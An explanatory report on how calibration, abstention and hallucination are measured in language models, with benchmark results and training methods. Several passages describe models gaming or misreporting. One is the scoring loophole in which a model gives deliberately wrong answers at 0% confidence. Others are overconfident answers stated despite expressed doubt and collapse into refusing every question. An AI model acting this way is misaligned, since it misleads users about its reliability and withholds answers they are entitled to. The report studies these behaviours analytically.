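A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 on an easy test where it gets 85% right, and 0.50 on a hard one where it gets 40% right. Its Brier scores on the two tests are 0.13 and 0.49. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that published calibration comparisons often reward accuracy. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of open models, the further one model was ahead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two gaps.

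Yang and colleagues propose comparing models at equal accuracy. One of their methods keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another reweights the stronger model's answers. For example, if one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, each of the stronger model's correct answers counts as 0.75 and each wrong answer as 2, which lowers its weighted accuracy to 60%. When the models stated their confidence as a number, this reweighting reversed the ECE ranking in 53% of comparisons between large and small models. In some conditions, the ranking reversed about as often when a model was compared with and without its reasoning mode.

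Reweighting can also mislead. Suppose the stronger model always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while the weaker one always states 60% and is right 60% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. After reweighting, the stronger model still states 80% but is right only 60% of the time, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 and it appears worse than the weaker model. A reversal is therefore good reason to doubt the original ranking, but only weak evidence for the new one. Yang and colleagues describe the method as diagnostic and recommend reading its results alongside the usual scores.

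### Abstention changes which answers count

Many evaluations can score confidence only on attempted questions, so a change in the abstention rate changes the sample. If the original model in the worked example declined the 40 questions it answered at 60% confidence, its ECE would rise from 0.09 to 0.15, because those answers were well calibrated, while its Brier score would improve from 0.222 to 0.210. Calibration would appear to have worsened and the forecasts to have improved, even though the remaining answers and their confidence levels were unchanged.

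This makes it hard to compare a cautious model with one that attempts nearly everything. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted about half as many questions as o4-mini, so calibration scores for their attempted answers would cover very different sets of questions. An evaluator can avoid this by telling the model to answer every question and then measuring its confidence in those answers, as Moon did. That measures how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, but users would see only some of those answers.

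Missing data causes a similar selection effect. Kim and Kang dropped replies from which their software couldn't extract both an answer and a probability. In the worst case this removed about 10% of replies, because long answers often hit the length limit before the model gave a probability.

### Four ways to read confidence

Researchers have four main ways to get a confidence figure from a model, and they need not give the same result.

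The model's token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence estimate. A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes this standard method. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, which corrects for length. Both versions still depend on the wording as well as on the model's confidence in the fact. A model may give a high total probability to John F. Kennedy as the answer but split it between the full name, "Kennedy" and "JFK", so that none of them scores highly. Developers of closed models also tend to limit access to these probabilities.

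Asking for a percentage works with any chatbot, but the replies tend to cluster on a few values such as 95%, according to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026). If most answers have the same confidence, no threshold can separate them. The paper proposes using the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this simply, by averaging over the possible first digits after the decimal point and counting each as the middle of its range, such as 0.95 for 9. If a model has a 60% chance of writing 9, a 30% chance of writing 8 and a 10% chance of writing 5, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. Stated confidence also depends on how the request is phrased, though *Calibration Is Not Enough*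 (2026) found that larger models were more stable across phrasings.

A third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. If seven of ten replies give the same answer, confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same. It also fails on misconceptions, since a model that has learned something false may repeat it in all ten replies.

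The last method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the token "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) introduced this method, called P(True). It avoids the problem of alternative wordings because there are only two possible replies. But the resulting number is not necessarily a calibrated probability, and Moon treated it as one only after adjusting it using graded answers.

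### The same answers, measured twice

Studies that compare these methods have reached different conclusions. According to Kim and Kang's review, one 2023 study found that stated percentages were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the model's output distribution, while a 2024 study found that token probabilities were better on less common questions. Another 2024 study found that agreement between samples was better than stated percentages.

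Kim and Kang show that the winner can change even when the answers stay the same. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. Keeping the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, they then measured the answer's token probability twice, once after only the question followed by "Answer:" and once after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

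| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, question only | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

By AUROC, the stated probability ranks answers better than the token probability computed from the question alone, but worse than the token probability computed under the original prompt. The better method changed between the two prompts in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the confidence intervals supported a winner both times. It also changed in 8 combinations under ECE, although the average ECE for token probability was almost identical under the two prompts. Average token confidence still differed greatly. It was 0.149 with the question alone, mostly below accuracy, and 0.732 with the original prompt, above accuracy in every combination.

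Most of the shift appeared when the prompt included an instruction to reply with only a short guess. This is likely because a chat model tends to answer a plain question with a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to opening with a bare name, however confident it is in the fact. Kim and Kang recommend that anyone using confidence to withhold answers measure it with the prompt they will use in practice, because a threshold set under one prompt doesn't transfer to another.

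The percentages that models state as their confidence also often fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang showed models either a reference answer or a plausible wrong answer written by another model, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Models gave the reference answers only 5.6 points more confidence on average. They gave both answers the same figure in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer a higher one in 22%. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, confidence changed by 11 points depending on which form of the correct answer the model saw. The tests mostly used short questions and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The token probabilities of four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were also sensitive to the prompt, but Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering.

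### Long answers and words like "probably"

A short answer contains one claim, so the meaning of its confidence is clear. A biography might contain 20, and "90% confident" could mean either that the whole text has a 90% chance of being free of errors or that about 90% of the claims are right. If each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, biographies contain 19 correct claims on average, but only 36% of them are entirely correct. A stated confidence of 95% is then perfectly calibrated for individual claims but 59 percentage points too high for whole biographies.

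Errors within a real answer probably aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and date of death wrong together. Atomic calibration scores the confidence of each claim separately, which makes clear what each figure refers to. But 20 claims about one person provide less evidence than 20 unrelated answers, so treating them as independent makes the measurement look more precise than it is. The result also depends on how the evaluator splits the text, because counting "she was a scientist" as a separate claim adds one that is easy to get right.

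Token probabilities are even less informative for long answers. A 200-token reply in which every token has a probability of 98% has a total probability below 2%, while the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 98%. Neither figure estimates the chance that the reply is correct, since most of the tokens only affect its wording.

In ordinary conversation, models express doubt in words more often than in percentages, and readers disagree about what the words mean. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

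Calibration is hard to measure when a chatbot expresses confidence in words, because readers interpret those words differently. Suppose that 70% of the answers it introduces with "probably" are correct. A reader who takes the word to mean 55% will find the chatbot too cautious, and one who takes it to mean 85% will find it overconfident. An evaluator who converts hedges into percentages has to choose a percentage for each one, and the calibration score depends on that choice. It can also be unclear what a hedge covers. In "she was probably born in Leeds in 1912", the doubt may concern the city, the year or both.

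### What happens after pretraining

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word, which tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a word follows a given text half the time, a model that gives it a probability of 50% has a lower training loss than one that gives it 80%. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer, which can change the probabilities.

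OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007 and the finished model 0.074. Kadavath and colleagues had reported a milder result the year before. Their models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between replies, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, largely corrected this. Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities less extreme without changing which option it ranks highest. RLHF had apparently distorted the scale of the models' confidence more than the information in it, as with the model in the worked example, which only needed its 90% relabelled as 75%.

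Kalai and colleagues expect any model that has learned not to make things up to lose some calibration, because their lower bound on false answers applies to models whose probabilities still match their training text. But they mean the calibration of the text a model generates. A model could lose that and still give accurate percentages when asked how confident it is, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one kind of calibration for evidence about the other.

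More recent work mostly agrees that ordinary post-training increases overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this partly to benchmarks that don't measure calibration and partly to the chat format. Models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Moon measured the change between training stages in the same four model families as before, using 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence, the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was 9.3 points higher after preference training than after the preceding stage, which trains on example replies. This is an observational comparison of related training recipes for small models, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

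Later training can also improve calibration when designed to. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses differences in a model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration without lower accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that its method, CalibSFT, lowered ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on the kind of questions it trained on, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. These figures average the stated confidence of repeated answers that agree. Even after training, the error on other kinds of questions was larger than the original error on the trained kind. Other developers include the Brier score in the reward.

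### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The most prominent public calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The original model in the worked example would score about 12 on this measure instead of 9.

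When *Humanity's Last Exam* appeared in early 2025, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration error above 80. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found significantly lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors. By August 2025, the most accurate model in Scale AI's table for the exam had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. In September 2026, the leader had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39.

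Higher accuracy could account for much of this apparently steady progress in calibration. The table below uses Scale's results from 1 May 2026, as listed in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, calculated from those results, shows the confidence that would produce the same calibration error if a model stated it for every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
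|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error is less than half of Nova Pro's, but a model that stated about 83% confidence in every answer could have produced either result. Real models vary their confidence, so the last column is only an upper limit on their average confidence. Still, most of the table's range in calibration error, from 38 to 80, could come from differences in accuracy alone.

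Models with nearly equal accuracy give a fairer comparison. In Scale's September table, another model has 46.5% accuracy, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but a calibration error of only 20, so its average confidence can be at most about 67%. The large gap between the two models' calibration errors must come from how they state their confidence. A model can therefore have low calibration error on very hard questions without giving up accuracy.

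The way the exam was built also exaggerates overconfidence. Its makers accepted a short-answer question for review only if several leading models had failed it. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right, it will appear overconfident by 80 percentage points on a test made up of only the 20 it got wrong. Newer models not used in the selection should be less affected, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes. Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, and the exam's makers partially replicated the finding.

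A revised version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, has had a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. The corrections should lower measured calibration error and the harder questions should raise it, so results from the two versions won't be directly comparable. Some recent entries also have no calibration figure. Scale marks Claude Sonnet 5.5 as new in its September table and lists an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration error.

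## Do models that know more also guess less, and can training improve both?

A developer can reduce a model's errors by making it decline more questions, but the model will then usually give fewer correct answers. Teaching the model more facts, or making it better at recognizing which facts it has learned, can reduce errors without reducing correct answers. A curve of error against coverage helps distinguish these changes.

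To draw the curve, an evaluator makes the model answer every question on a test and ranks the answers from most to least confident. The evaluator then works down the ranking and plots the error rate against coverage, both as shares of all questions. If p(u) is the chance that the answer at position u in the ranking is correct, with u running from 0 to 1, the error rate at coverage k is

$$E(k) = \int_0^k \bigl(1 - p(u)\bigr)\,du.$$

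The slope at any point is the chance that the next answer is wrong. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is a straight line. If the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, the curve stays at zero until the correct answers run out and then climbs at 45 degrees. Real models fall in between. A model that follows a confidence threshold t stops where the slope reaches 1 − t.

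Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 20% chance on each of 60 others, and can tell the two groups apart. The table shows its average results when it answers only the first group, when it answers all 100, and after two kinds of improvement.

| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answers the 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
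| Original, answers everything | 100 | 48 | 52 | −4 |
| Learns 20 more of the facts | 60 | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| Separates known from unknown better | 50 | 47 | 3 | 44 |

The first two rows are points on the same curve. In the third row, 20 questions have moved from the 20% group to the 90% group. The model in the last row would still get 48 right if it answered everything, but it has a 94% chance on half the questions and a 2% chance on the rest. Both improvements lower the curve.

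A published result is normally a single point, so it doesn't show which curve the model is on. But when a model moves along one curve by withholding more answers, it gives fewer correct ones, unless every withheld answer was wrong. So if a new model makes far fewer errors than its predecessor and gets just as many questions right, withholding more answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The older model may also have done worse than its own curve allows, by declining some questions despite fairly high confidence while guessing at others, as Moon's small models sometimes did.

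### How AA-Omniscience works

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes enough figures from its AA-Omniscience benchmark to place many leading models on this kind of plot. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system that uses GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system also filtered the questions for difficulty by trying them on models from several laboratories.

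Models answer without search tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. It doesn't specify how much better, so it is not quite an open rubric, which would state the scores.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, puts each reply into one of four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the reply counts as not attempted. So does a reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible answers, even if one is right.

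With C correct and W wrong answers out of N, the benchmark's two distinctive metrics are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{C-W}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{N-C}.$$

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero in the net score, but both are included in the denominator of the hallucination rate. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the error rate is h(1 − a) and the net score, as a fraction, is a − h(1 − a). Any two of the three published figures (accuracy, hallucination rate and net score) therefore determine the third, apart from rounding.

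Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each error instead of a full point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. They also warn that questions written by GPT-5 might favour related models, and that the all-English question set relies heavily on sources from English-speaking countries.

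Developers could also train on the 10% of questions that Jackson and colleagues released, but the net scores of 86 models show little sign of this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) compares these scores on public and private questions and reports an average difference of 0.2 points.

### Why the hallucination rate can mislead

A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it gave a wrong answer every time it failed to give a correct one. A model that gets 10 wrong and declines the other 90 has a rate of only 10%, even though it made the same number of errors and gave no correct answers.

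The hallucination rate also improves when a model abstains too much. If the first model declined 40 of the questions it had answered correctly, its rate would drop from 100% to 20%, because its 10 errors would be divided by the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of by 10. Learning more facts can raise the rate. In the table of 100 questions, the model that learned 20 more facts had a better net score than the cautious original, but its hallucination rate rose from 6% to 13%.

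The hallucination rate is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. But each model fails on different questions. A very accurate model fails only on the hardest questions and any with faulty answer keys, so comparing its rate with a much weaker model's doesn't hold difficulty constant.

MiniCPM5-1B, a small model from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, is an extreme case. It has one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings on the original questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that it had a net score of −1 and declined the vast majority of questions. Even allowing for rounding, the hallucination rate and net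 score imply that it answered at most about 1% of questions correctly, or about 60 out of 6,000.

Similar-sized models that guessed had net scores between −70 and −89. A model at −89 could have up to five times as many correct answers as MiniCPM5-1B, but it would also have more than 5,000 wrong ones. Saying "I don't know" is therefore a reasonable policy for a model this small, but it isn't evidence that the model knows much. On the model's Hugging Face page, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked whether the near-zero rate was a mistake. The reply, apparently from the developers, said that a small model can get such a rate by refusing often, and recommended reading it together with the answer rate and accuracy.

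### Results on the original questions

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, because it declined more of the questions it would have got wrong. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Claude's hallucination rate as 48%. The paper gives 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5.

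VentureBeat reported that by January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 54%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33, which implies an accuracy of about 55%.

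The table compares these models with three others. Some values are derived from the published figures: the error rates, the selective accuracies, the net scores of the first two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate. Selective accuracy here excludes partial answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Net score | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
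| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 10 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 | 74% |

When they answered, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were right about equally often. Haiku made fewer errors because it attempted far fewer questions. Its hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, and Jackson and colleagues class it as one of the more reliable models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also have equal selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions a model answers), although one guessed much more than the other.

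Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 but a lower error rate, because it got so many more questions right that there were fewer left to get wrong. A small part of its 24-point gain in accuracy may come from grading, but grading can't plausibly account for all of it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that more robust grading had slightly raised scores on several tests, including this one.

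Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate was about 18 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, while its accuracy was roughly the same. If Google had only made the old model abstain more often, almost all of the newly withheld answers would have to have been wrong. That seems unlikely, since Kalai and colleagues' consistency check lowered the same model's accuracy on SimpleQA by 10 points while removing a similar share of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably either has more knowledge or makes better use of its confidence, but we can't tell which from these figures.

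OpenAI's models improved in a similar way. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest reasoning setting, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The company adds that some other models have lowered their hallucination rate but became less accurate.

Models that know more don't reliably guess less. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to have higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported the same pattern and offered it to explain why Gemini 3 Pro had high accuracy but hallucinated frequently. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than much larger models. Size seems to help mainly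 with how many facts a model can recall, while how readily it guesses seems to depend more on how its developer trained it.

### Results on the revised questions

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions, and the company's composite index gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate. The revision removed saturated questions, which most models were already getting right. Most models score lower on the new version because it is harder, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

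On 1 November 2026, a different model led each of the three metrics. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). These standings predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out later that month.

Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it must have answered 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly. Of the answers each model gave in full, about 93% of Carbon's and 76% of Fable's were right. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

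A low hallucination rate, such as Argon's 4%, doesn't show how many questions a model answered correctly. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46, which puts its accuracy below about 49%. It gave wrong answers to only 2% to 4% of all questions, but it also answered at least 9% fewer of the questions correctly than Carbon did. Argon could probably have answered some of the questions it declined. To find out, an evaluator would have to make it answer every question and grade the answers it would normally withhold.

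### Questions that have no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so a perfect model would never abstain. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, mostly tests questions that models should decline. Its 20 datasets include questions that rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail, or ask about things that nobody knows, along with answerable questions for comparison. Across 20 models, size made little difference to how often they abstained when they should have.

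Reasoning training rewards a model for working step by step to an answer that a program can check. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparisons, it made abstention worse, reducing it by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that the training covers most. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A likely cause is that the training problems all have solutions, so a model gets no reward for pointing out that a problem lacks information and may get one for making an assumption and carrying on.

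The finding comes from a few open models of early 2025, so it may not describe current ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning training can improve abstention if it also rewards brevity. GPT-6 Astra's lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that a model can reason at length and still decline more often, though that benchmark tests whether a model notices gaps in its own knowledge rather than in the question.

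AbstentionBench's main measure, recall, is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. A model that declined everything would have perfect recall, so higher recall can reflect either better judgement or simply more refusals. The benchmark also reports precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which falls when a model declines answerable questions.

### Teaching abstention by example

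The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to fine-tune it on examples of abstention. Developers can ask the model questions and replace its wrong answers with "I don't know". But the model may not learn to abstain on other subjects, and it may learn to say "I don't know" too often.

Rewriting a small share of a model's fine-tuning examples can have a large effect on how often it abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which examples most affected abstention in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then changed 2.5% of the examples and retrained each model. Doubling the weight of those examples or deleting them had weak, inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers as abstentions consistently raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined, and rewriting them as direct answers lowered it. Rewriting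 randomly chosen examples had much less effect.

In one group of examples, the effect was often large early in training and then faded, so a developer who tested only an early version might overestimate it. Luo and colleagues also mainly measure recall, which doesn't show whether the models lost correct answers elsewhere. They report that the changes stayed concentrated on related behaviour and didn't reduce the models' general capabilities.

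### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a prepared list of what the model knows. The model writes several replies to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. The usual binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

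Suppose a model writes eight replies to one question, with two correct, four wrong and two abstentions. Under binary rewards (1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else), the average is 0.25. Wrong answers and abstentions are both 0.25 below average, so training discourages them equally. Under three-valued rewards (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer), the average is −0.25. Abstentions are now 0.25 above average and wrong answers 0.75 below, so the model learns to abstain more on questions like this one.

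If instead five replies are correct, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the three-valued average is 0.5. Abstentions then fall below average, so training discourages them. The reward encourages abstention where wrong answers outnumber correct ones and discourages it where they don't, and nobody has to label the questions in advance. This is the same 50% confidence threshold as before, because the reward equals one question's contribution to the net score.

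Across four tests of factual knowledge, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with binary-reward training and raised truthfulness, defined as correct answers minus wrong ones, by 21.1%. If both changes are in percentage points, accuracy must have fallen by about 8 points, because errors fell by more than truthfulness rose. The trained models would then have withheld some correct answers along with the wrong ones. This would raise a score that deducts one point per error, but lower a score that deducts less than about a quarter of a point.

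### Collapse and over-abstention

The three-valued reward can also teach a model to abstain on every question. Consider a model with a 90% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly and a 15% chance on each of another 80. If it answers all 100, it gets 30 right and 70 wrong on average, scoring −40. The best policy is to answer only the 20, which scores 16 on average. But if the model has not yet learned to tell the two groups apart, abstaining more often across all questions raises its average score, until it abstains on everything and scores 0.

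Training can get stuck when a model always abstains. If all eight replies to a question are abstentions, they all earn 0 and none is above average, so the question provides no training signal. A model that never abstains has the reverse problem, because training can't reinforce a reply that the model never produces. Developers can reduce the first risk by starting with a smaller penalty or by including enough questions that the model answers well. They can reduce the second by first fine-tuning the model on examples of abstention.

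MiniCPM5-1B's results look much like such a collapse, although OpenBMB may not have used this reward. But declining almost every question is close to the best policy for a model that can answer hardly any of them, whereas it would be a failure in a model that knows as much as Gemini 3 Pro. It therefore helps to report wrong and right abstentions separately, as *Abstain-R1* does.

An experiment on a model's internal activations shows how easily the two rise together. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail. One pair might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. Other pairs contrasted clear questions with ambiguous ones, or harmless requests with harmful ones. For each kind, they averaged the difference in activations across 64 pairs,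 then added this average to or subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it answered new questions.

Adding the difference at some middle layers made the model decline more ambiguous questions and more questions about invented things. For all three kinds of pair, it also made the model decline more questions that had clear answers. Subtracting the difference made the model answer more of the questions it should have declined. Adding or subtracting the difference mostly changes how willing the model is to answer, but doesn't help it tell which questions it should answer.

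Each difference also affected the types of question meant for the others, so pushing the model to refuse harmful requests could make it decline ambiguous ones. Itai and colleagues counted a question as answerable if it was clear, harmless and about something real, whether or not the model knew the answer. Their over-abstention rate therefore includes some cases where the model was right to decline, and we can't tell from the experiment how many correct answers were lost.

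### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to report its confidence and leave the decision about whether to use the answer to someone else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RLCR, which adds the Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence c. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

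$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

A model that is right 30% of the time but always states 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99 for each correct answer and −0.81 for each wrong one, for an average of −0.27 per answer. If it states 30% confidence instead, the rewards are 0.51 and −0.09, for an average of 0.09 per answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being correct and stating that probability as its confidence.

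Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a model can satisfy calibration scores by giving wrong answers at 0% confidence. Rewarding correctness closes this loophole, but the penalty must also have a limit. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Under that penalty, an honest 50% guess would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

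Damani and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR were about as accurate as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but much better calibrated. Expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. RLCR also improved calibration on kinds of tasks not included in training, where ordinary reinforcement learning tended to make it worse.

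Better calibration doesn't necessarily lower the error-coverage curve. The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, and relabelling the confidence scores can fix calibration without changing that ranking. To show that training has improved a model's judgement, an evaluator needs to compare error rates at the same coverage before and after training. The single accuracy and hallucination figures that most leaderboards publish don't allow this comparison.

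## Are longer answers less accurate?

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience grade each reply as a whole, which works when the reply is a name or a date. A 300-word biography contains dozens of statements, and often most are true and a few are false. If a grader marked the biography wrong for one bad date, it would score the same as an entirely invented one, so evaluators grade each statement separately.

### Splitting an answer into claims

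FActScore, which Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, introduced a method that later measures followed. A language model splits the reply into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two atomic facts, her birthplace and her prizes. A model then checks each atomic fact against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports.

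A single Wikipedia page often lacks the evidence needed to check a claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page mentions this but Flaherty's doesn't, so FActScore wrongly marks the claim as unsupported. Splitting a response into separate claims can also remove context, leaving a claim about "the film" without its title.

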